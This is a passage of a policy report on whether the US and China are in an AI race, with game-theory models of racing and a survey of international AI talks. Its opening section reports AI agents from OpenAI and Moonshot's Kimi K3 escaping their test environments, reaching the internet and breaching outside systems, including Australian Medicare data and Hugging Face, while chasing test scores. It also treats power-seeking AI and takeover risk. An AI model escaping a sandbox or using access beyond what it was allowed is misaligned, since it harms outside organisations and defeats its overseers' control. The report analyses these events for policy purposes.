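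OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it e-mailed a public address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Documents released in November showed that the message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations around the world about similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

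These accidents show that one company's tests can harm people in other organisations and countries who had no say in them and may not know about them. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have discussed would not have helped much here, because OpenAI knew for weeks before it told the affected government.

The problem is not confined to American models. Moon (2026) reported in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also found loopholes in its test environment and got onto the internet. It did not try to break into anyone else's systems. But Moonshot has released the model for anyone to download, and the American firm that ran the test said the model lacked guardrails to stop people from using it for hacking, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment,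 researchers say*.

The accidents are weaker evidence for the larger claims. At least some of the OpenAI models involved were unreleased and had fewer safeguards than the public versions, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what ordinary users would see. Nothing in the accounts connects either accident to competition with China. The agents were also trying to get a test score and some statistics, which is very different from trying to take power.

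The harm also fell mostly on outsiders, so the accidents were more like an oil spill than like two drivers going over a cliff. Such accidents justify safety rules and prompt warnings, but they give two rivals a reason to slow down only if the rivals expect the next one to hurt them too. OpenAI did bear some of the consequences. It apologised publicly, and after the Hugging Face attack it said it had slowed some of its research and strengthened its security, so competition had not made restraint impossible.

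### The employees' letter

Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 people who work at frontier AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

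The signatories include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they want the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. OpenAI responded that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

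These signatories know the technology and earn their living from its progress, so their worry deserves some weight. But signing required little of them, because the statement commits no company to anything and makes the government responsible for the next step.

Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote that it is by default in the interest of individual companies and countries to go as fast as they can, even though it is bad for humanity, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. The academic argument from Grace and Rendall's group differs, because they think racing may be bad even for the country that does it. If they are right, persuading leaders of the danger would do much to prevent a race. If Jain is right, leaders who fully understood the danger would race anyway unless an agreement could hold their rivals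 back.

### Objections

Many people think loss of control is too speculative to guide policy. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real threat. Their example shows that a danger can be real even if it is hard to conceive of, but it doesn't show that loss of control is likely.

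In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 researchers, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. These are opinions, and being good at building AI may not make someone good at predicting its effects. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

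Advocates of racing cannot easily dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though, because the decisive strategic advantage they hope to gain also depends on AI that nobody has built. To expect that advantage without the danger, they must believe that AI will become powerful enough to dominate other countries before it becomes too powerful to control. That could be true, but they would need to argue for it separately.

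Another objection is that the accidents so far have done little damage. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and Kwon said the breach was not very sophisticated. But Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was far more alarmed. According to Mother Jones, she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier, and that she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

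Her 50 per cent is a personal impression, and nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. The small damage is not very reassuring, because it depended on what the agents were trying to do, and agents with a more harmful aim might have escaped in the same way. But people noticed both accidents and responded to them. Other industries have become safer this way, though it works only while accidents remain small enough to learn from.

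Many of the people who warn of a shared danger are ahead in AI, which counts against the suspicion that such warnings serve whoever is behind. Dodge and Hochberg make a version of that argument when they say that a general slowdown would help China catch up. But Amodei and Pachocki help run two of the leading companies. Sullivan worked to preserve the American lead while in office, yet he lists AI that pursues the wrong aims among the reasons for direct talks with Beijing, along with terrorism and accidental war.

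Talk of a race also benefits some people. Grace wrote in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft matters little to most people, but it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. Since both kinds of talk benefit someone, it makes more sense to look at the terms of each proposal. A freeze at today's capabilities would preserve the American lead, while a slowdown only at the frontier would give China time to catch up.

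### What countries could do alone or together

Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with steps that need no agreement. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to prevent this has a strong reason to tell them. They compare this to the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing might be harder with AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product or a better weapon.

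They would also bring Chinese experts into existing international discussions of AI safety and have the two countries do safety research together. They think this could succeed even if more ambitious plans failed. *Against racing to AGI* suggests further subjects for cooperation, including preventing severe misuse, helping societies adapt and checking that each side keeps its promises.

The more ambitious plans include a worldwide moratorium, an international agency to regulate superintelligence, and a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on capability could last, even if governments accepted the monitoring, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on hardware that anyone can buy. They think it may be more practical to steer development towards AI that helps defenders more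 than attackers, though they admit nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. This might give time for safety research and negotiation. But if companies learned to stop cyberattacks and other sabotage, states would have only missiles to stop a project, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it had misjudged what was inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether such threats would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would, and they recommend cooperation with much more confidence.

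## When racing pays and when it does not

Whether racing is rational for a state depends on the value of winning, the risk of an AI disaster and what its rival will probably do. Racing can therefore be rational even for a state that fears a disaster, and holding back can be rational even for one that badly wants to win. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these factors interact.

### A worked example

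Two states each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50 points. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20, unless the racing state's AI causes a disaster, which happens with probability p and leaves both with nothing. If both race, neither gets ahead, so each again gets 50 if there is no disaster. But either state's AI could now cause one, so the probability of avoiding disaster is (1 − p)².

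If p is zero, the points add up to 100 in every outcome, and subtracting 50 from each score makes the game zero-sum. So in this example, only the danger gives the two states anything to negotiate about.

Now suppose p is 0.2. A state that races alone can expect 80 × 0.8 = 64 points and leaves its rival with 20 × 0.8 = 16. If both race, each can expect 50 × 0.8² = 32. The first number in each cell belongs to the state choosing the row.

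| p = 0.2 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| Race | 64, 16 | 32, 32 |

A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (64 against 50) or races too (32 against 16). In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore race and get 32 each, although each would get 50 if both held back.

| p = 0.5 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
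| Hold back | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| Race | 40, 10 | 12.5, 12.5 |

When p = 0.5, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to match its rival. If the rival holds back, a state gets 50 by holding back too and 40 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 12.5 by racing and 10 by holding back.

If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing only if 80(1 − p) is more than 50, which means p is below 0.375. If its rival races, the state does better by racing only if 50(1 − p)² is more than 20(1 − p), which means p is below 0.6. So racing is always better below 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.6, holding back is better only if the rival does the same, so the choice depends on trust. Above 0.6, a state should hold back even if it knows that its rival is racing.

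The trust a state needs in its rival also varies a lot within the middle range. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. At p = 0.4, holding back is worth 50q + 12(1 − q) and racing is worth 48q + 18(1 − q), so a state should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will. At p = 0.5 the threshold falls to 20 per cent, so a state can hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

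### Why beliefs matter so much

The thresholds depend on the prize. If the winner got 95 and the loser 5, racing would always be better up to a p of about 0.47, and holding back would always be better only above 0.9. For an official who thinks losing is as bad as disaster, no level of danger justifies restraint against a rival who races. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that this attitude, which they compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

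The thresholds also depend on how bad the disaster is. In the example, disaster scores zero, only 20 points worse than losing, but few people would score human extinction that high. If disaster left each side with minus 100, racing would always be better only when the risk was below about 17 per cent, and holding back would always be better when it was above 20 per cent.

Nearly half of the researchers in Grace's 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 10 per cent or more. If p is also 10 per cent, a state that races against a restrained rival has nine chances in ten of gaining 30 points. It should therefore hold back only if it would lose more than 270 points in a disaster, nine times what it stands to gain. It is easy to accept that extinction would be that bad, but hard to accept that an accident from which the world would recover would be. The survey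 figure differs somewhat from p because it covers the whole danger from advanced AI, while p is only the danger that racing adds. The example also assumes that holding back is perfectly safe.

Governments act on what they believe p to be. Suppose one government thinks it is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.5. The first will race whatever the other does. The second knows this and, by its own estimate, gets 12.5 if it races too and 10 if it holds back, so the first government's lower estimate leads both to race.

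But if good evidence persuades the first government that the danger is 0.5, it no longer wants to race against a restrained rival, even without an agreement. Shared evidence about the danger can therefore matter as much as a treaty, though it won't always help. Raising a government's estimate from 0.2 to 0.3 changes nothing, and honest research might lower the estimate.

The two games also require different agreements. At p = 0.2, a state gains 14 points by cheating on a restrained rival, so an agreement has to include a penalty that outweighs this gain. In the stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it is sure enough that the other will show restraint, and verification can provide some of that assurance.

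### Models with more racers, and with luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

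In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n equal teams, it already had a one-in-n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own project more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, the result is full safety.

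With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams would each choose 0.2, raising that chance to 80 per cent. With only two teams and e at 0.5, both would take every precaution.

What the teams know about one another matters too. These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

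| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

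Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When teams can see each other's progress, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and takes full precautions only if its lead is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues found that universal ignorance was never more dangerous than the alternatives. In 2013 they thought it was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. This is no longer the case, since companies now publish test results and sell models that their rivals can examine.

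The highest score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the setup, for two states, but lets the one behind win sometimes. "Decisiveness" is the paper's term for how much a lead affects the odds of winning. When decisiveness is zero, each state has an even chance. When it is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 about 95 per cent. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

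Adding luck also changes the result about information. States that can see each other's progress may relax if they are far apart or cut corners if they are close. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. So whether Washington and Beijing would be safer knowing more about each other's progress depends partly on how much a small lead is worth.

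They also consider the case where the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too. States then take even less care, because a state's caution slows only itself, while the benefit is shared with its rival.

Another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, covers the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or that state is not very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a related result, that a wide gap between rivals makes a race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. Supporters of export controls want to widen the gap, but if the controls also increase hostility, the wider gap could make the race more dangerous.

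None of these models rests on measurements of real AI projects, so they can show the direction of a pressure but not its strength. They also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally, that the racers agree about how the danger arises, and that more safety means less speed. But developers disagree a great deal about the danger, and some safety work makes a product better.

### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the case for calling off a race is stronger when the competitors are closer. They wrote after DeepSeek had released a model that matched one of OpenAI's and many Americans had concluded that the United States must race harder.

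They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may reasonably run if the opponent has all ten miles to go. But if both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they obviously should.

The argument holds even if AI itself poses no danger. Suppose p is zero in the example above, and racing gives each of two evenly matched states an equal chance of scoring 80 or 20. Each would average 50, the same as by holding back, but a cautious government would prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of being dominated by its rival. If both states dislike risk, they can therefore both gain from a deal, even though the game is zero-sum in points.

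Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race has no finish line and that each extra step ahead may be worth more than the last. For instance, a 5 per cent lead in AI might bring 5 per cent more of the world's output, while a 10 per cent lead might bring 20 per cent more. They accept that such "momentum" gives a state that is already ahead reason to race harder. But extra effort gains least when two rivals are level, and the other side can match it.

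This reply is weaker than the footrace itself. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow by itself, and a government that looks ahead will value the first step for what it leads to. In the models above, rivals cut the most corners when they can see that they are close. A close race makes a truce more valuable but also more tempting to break. The footrace leaves out that temptation because each runner can see whether the other has set off.

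The proposed remedy is a joint frontier AI laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive and equal control for both governments, so that both countries get the strongest systems at about the same time. It would work only while each side was confident that the other had no better system in secret. The argument also applies best to evenly matched rivals. Most estimates put China some months behind, so an American could accept the whole argument and still decide to race.

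### What would make it a stag hunt

Babic and Wong arrive at the stag hunt differently, by considering what kind of good AI is. Many people can use a model at once, but a company can shut some of them out, as OpenAI did with Chinese users. Babic and Wong think a race requires a different kind of prize, one that only one side can enjoy and that neither can shut the other out of. Their "stag" is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes and partly gaining from trade in AI.

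Ordinary commercial use of AI need not be zero-sum. An American hospital loses nothing if a Chinese hospital has the same software. But a military lead is valuable only because the other side lacks it, even if both could in principle run the same model.

Suppose cooperation in this example were worth 85 points to each side, thanks to trade and shared research, and everything else stayed the same. The game would be a stag hunt even with no danger, because 85 is better than the 80 from racing alone. So Babic and Wong's argument requires either a high danger or gains from cooperation that exceed what a winner could take. They give reasons to think that cooperation is beneficial, but they don't show that the gains are that large.

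### The missile gap

A state can also race because it misjudges its rival. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an article in Foreign Policy. Americans called this supposed lead the missile gap.

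By 1961, when the Americans learned that they were actually ahead, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They think Khrushchev hoped the Americans would see themselves as hopelessly behind and give up. But he boasted without proving anything, so the Americans stayed afraid and built faster.

The usual lesson, that better intelligence would have prevented the race, is doubtful. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that its estimate was wrong. The mistake helped start the build-up, which continued after the estimate was corrected. The comparison with AI is also loose, because two countries stockpiling missiles are not competing to invent something first.

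Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too. In the same month as Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union surprised American policymakers by launching Sputnik, the first satellite. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, partly because the United States had underestimated Soviet progress. So the missile gap is a reason to check estimates of China's progress, but it doesn't show that they are too high.

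Some Americans may be making a similar mistake today. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as about to win, even though Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in tests over the past year. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, thinks people often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

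### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's published targets are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though Minval Politika notes that it is unclear what these percentages measure. The government wants a full "AI economy" and "AI society" by 2035, according to *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews.

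Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, writes that Beijing still invests in innovation but prioritizes cheap, open-weight models that it can export. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, puts more emphasis on domestic use that officials can monitor and steer. Neither describes China as rushing to build superintelligence. But China may have chosen this approach partly because it lacks chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the approach to constraints on the industry as well as to policy, so it doesn't show what Beijing would do with more computing power.

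Spending is similarly ambiguous. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for China's main players. The American figure is more than seven times the Chinese one, but the source is a trading website and the Chinese figure may be too low. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has arranged a $29.6 billion loan to help raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and that Tencent's second-quarter capital spending rose 176 per cent from a year earlier. Chinese companies are clearly in a hurry, but much of what they build will run shopping assistants and office software, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much will train frontier models.

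China has placed only small orders for Nvidia's H200 chips and seems to prefer building its own supply, which makes more sense if it expects a long contest. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to get it would dominate the rest, should want every good chip it could buy.

In September 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and urging all parties to work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo neither refused to slow down nor offered to. People have taken his answer as a rejection of a slowdown, but it fits at least as well as an objection to the continued chip restrictions that Amodei had also asked for. Lizzi Lee of the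 Asia Society told the reporters that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power.

Chinese officials do talk about the danger. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest such language in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

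Chinese companies sound more eager. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". It seems to the blogger that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, they could still end up racing towards superintelligence without their government deciding to race.

Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The public evidence mostly supports him. China wants to catch up and spread its AI widely, but there is little sign of a state-led race to superintelligence.

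That could change, partly because of what Americans say. Werner argues that if Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would have reason to do whatever it took to catch up or to stop everyone else, for instance by disrupting the production of advanced chips. In the example, an American who talks up the prize and announces a race lowers q, the probability each side assigns to the other holding back, and can turn a winnable stag hunt into a race.

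### How to tell which game it is

Some of the disagreement is about things people could observe, such as the gap between American and Chinese models. If that gap stays at about half a year while both improve, following the leader is easy and a small lead is unlikely to be decisive. If it starts to grow by itself once AI does most AI research, the case for expecting the winner to take everything will be much stronger.

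China's response to an American slowdown would be even more informative. If Chinese laboratories also slowed down because they had less to copy, the United States could hold back without losing much. If they sped up and overtook the American laboratories, the race would be much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The leading American companies could test this without giving up their whole lead by pausing for a few months and announcing the pause in advance.

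If Chinese companies stopped releasing open-weight models, that would also be a warning sign about Beijing's intentions, especially if researchers stopped publishing too. A state that believed it could gain a decisive lead would not let its companies give their best models away. An end to open releases would not be proof, though, because companies also close their models to make money.

The danger is the hardest to measure. American and Chinese researchers could run the same tests on the same models and check whether faster development goes with more serious failures. This would not give an exact value of p, but governments need to know only roughly which range p is in. Each government would also learn something about what the other believes.

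## Who has been at the table in international AI talks

Since 2023 governments have had many chances to tell each other how dangerous they think AI is. They have met at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, at conferences on military AI known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), at the United Nations, and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. These are the main meetings and proposals up to 4 December 2026:

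| Forum | Date | Who took part | Absent or declined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states endorsed, including the US and China | Russia absent | Non-binding call to action |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed, including the US and China | Russia absent; China missed some sessions | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
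| US-China talks, Geneva | May 2024 | Officials of both governments | All others | Exchange of views |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement | China attended but did not sign | Safety commitments from 16 companies |
| REAIM, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states endorsed, including the US | China attended but did not endorse; Russia absent | Non-binding blueprint |
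| Biden-Xi meeting, Lima | November 2024 | US, China | All others | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | About 60 countries signed, including China and India | US and UK declined | Statement on inclusive AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | Proposed by China | – | Proposal, with Shanghai as possible headquarters |
| REAIM, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states endorsed | US and China declined | Non-binding declaration |
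| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed, including the US, China and UK | – | Voluntary initiatives |
| Trump-Xi meeting, Beijing | May 2026 | US, China | All others | Plan for a protocol on non-state actors, according to the US |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | July 2026 | Nearly 170 states | More than 20 UN members absent | Discussion; second session in 2027 |
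| Trump-Xi meeting, Washington | September 2026 | US, China | All others | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| Trump-Xi meeting, Shenzhen | November 2026 | US, China | All others | Unwritten understanding on military AI, according to the US |
| US-China-Russia summit, Shenzhen | November 2026 | US, China, Russia | All others | Declaration that does not mention AI |

Nothing in the last column is legally binding. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024, but the convention exempts national defence, and neither China nor Russia helped to negotiate it.

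### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, drew protests from his own party when he invited China to Bletchley. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and signed the declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. But on the second day Sunak's government held sessions without China for "like-minded" countries, which agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

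Russia did not attend the Bletchley summit. It had no company near the frontier of AI, so the summit lost little expertise. But Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, which makes its absence from talks on military AI more serious. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories at Bletchley.

In Seoul six months later, leaders of ten countries and the EU held a session without China. Chinese officials came to the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign its statement. The most concrete result was a voluntary promise by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Zhipu. They promised to say in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own thresholds.

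France hosted the next summit, in February 2025, and gave more attention to investment, jobs and access to AI. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not properly address national security.

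A year later all three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which listed voluntary initiatives and contained no firm commitments. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of countries signing roughly tripled while the promises became vaguer. The vagueness may have had causes other than the number of signatories. Trump succeeded Biden in the same period, and France and India cared more than Britain had about the economic side of AI. In Paris, the United States objected to regulation, and a smaller meeting would not have removed that objection.

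None of these four declarations sets rules for military AI. Governments took that subject to other meetings.

### Military AI

At the first REAIM conference, held in The Hague in February 2023, before Bletchley, both the United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul, the endorsing states went further and affirmed that humans must stay in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse that text. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration, and only 35 of the 85 states present did.

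In Spain, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, since governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries stayed free. The REAIM texts are a weak test of that explanation because they are not binding, so a state that endorsed one would have given up very little. A government that refuses to endorse even a non-binding text may dislike the forum, or may object to international rules on principle, as the Trump administration often says it does.

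Russia takes part in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons held in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any participant can block a decision. They cover only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, which leaves out much of what armed forces want from AI, such as faster analysis of intelligence and advice to commanders.

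### The United Nations and the states outside the summits

In its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General examined membership in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the principles adopted by the G20 and the OECD. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, most of them in the global South, belonged to none of the initiatives. Only seven countries belonged to all seven.

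The second number is weaker evidence of exclusion than the figure of 118, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. The figure of 118 has limits too, since it leaves out regional agreements and is now two years old. The Paris and New Delhi declarations each had many more signatories than the Bletchley one.

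The main attempt to include everyone is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, "every country has a seat at the table of AI" for the first time. Attendance was nearly universal. Donmez (2026), reporting for Anadolu Agency, lists 170 countries, over 4,000 participants and more than 1,500 written submissions. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, despite its importance to chipmaking.

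The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, acknowledged in Geneva that AI "does not respect that line", since the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield. Diplomats from 170 countries could discuss a chatbot's effect on children, and Guterres asked them for a pledge on child safety, but the Dialogue had no mandate to address the use of the same model to choose military targets.

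Even within civilian AI, the participants had different concerns. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many speakers asked for some coordination of rules, but they offered few suggestions about where states might deal with AI as a danger to peace and security.

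The scholars think access to AI is the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. It is also where China has the most to offer. Xi has promised developing countries open models and shared computing. His premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China will find it easier to lead discussions about access if American diplomats stay out of them.

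The United States has been inconsistent about the UN's work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts by consensus, with no country calling for a vote. Six months later, the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

Donmez also quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that countries need not wait for all 193 members to agree before they act. She pointed to climate change and human rights, where smaller coalitions had moved first. The next session of the Dialogue is in New York in May 2027. At the rate AI is now advancing, the technology may be rather different by then.

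### Washington and Beijing in 2024

The United States and China held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them. Tarun Chhabra, the White House official who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation.

The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. US officials had said beforehand that those restrictions were not open to negotiation. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not announce a second round.

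The United States and China found it easier to cooperate at the UN. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, but neither required its sponsors to limit anything.

Biden and Xi achieved more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan said this simple statement had taken more than a year to negotiate. It covered only that decision and included no means of verification. But both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting, and they have not done the same for the military understanding reported from Shenzhen.

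### Beijing and Washington in 2026

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the United States and China would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. The two leaders also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

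Keeping models from non-state actors would be a large undertaking. A strict protocol would have to either ban open-weight models or exempt them, and Bessent did not say which in his description. The later announcements from Washington and Shenzhen focused on dialogue and warnings instead.

The first round of the new talks took place in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. Officials held it during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks, by contrast, were between national security and foreign ministry officials. Bessent is the main American voice on both trade and AI talks, which may help keep the dialogue going while trade relations are good but could also make it easy to suspend in a trade dispute.

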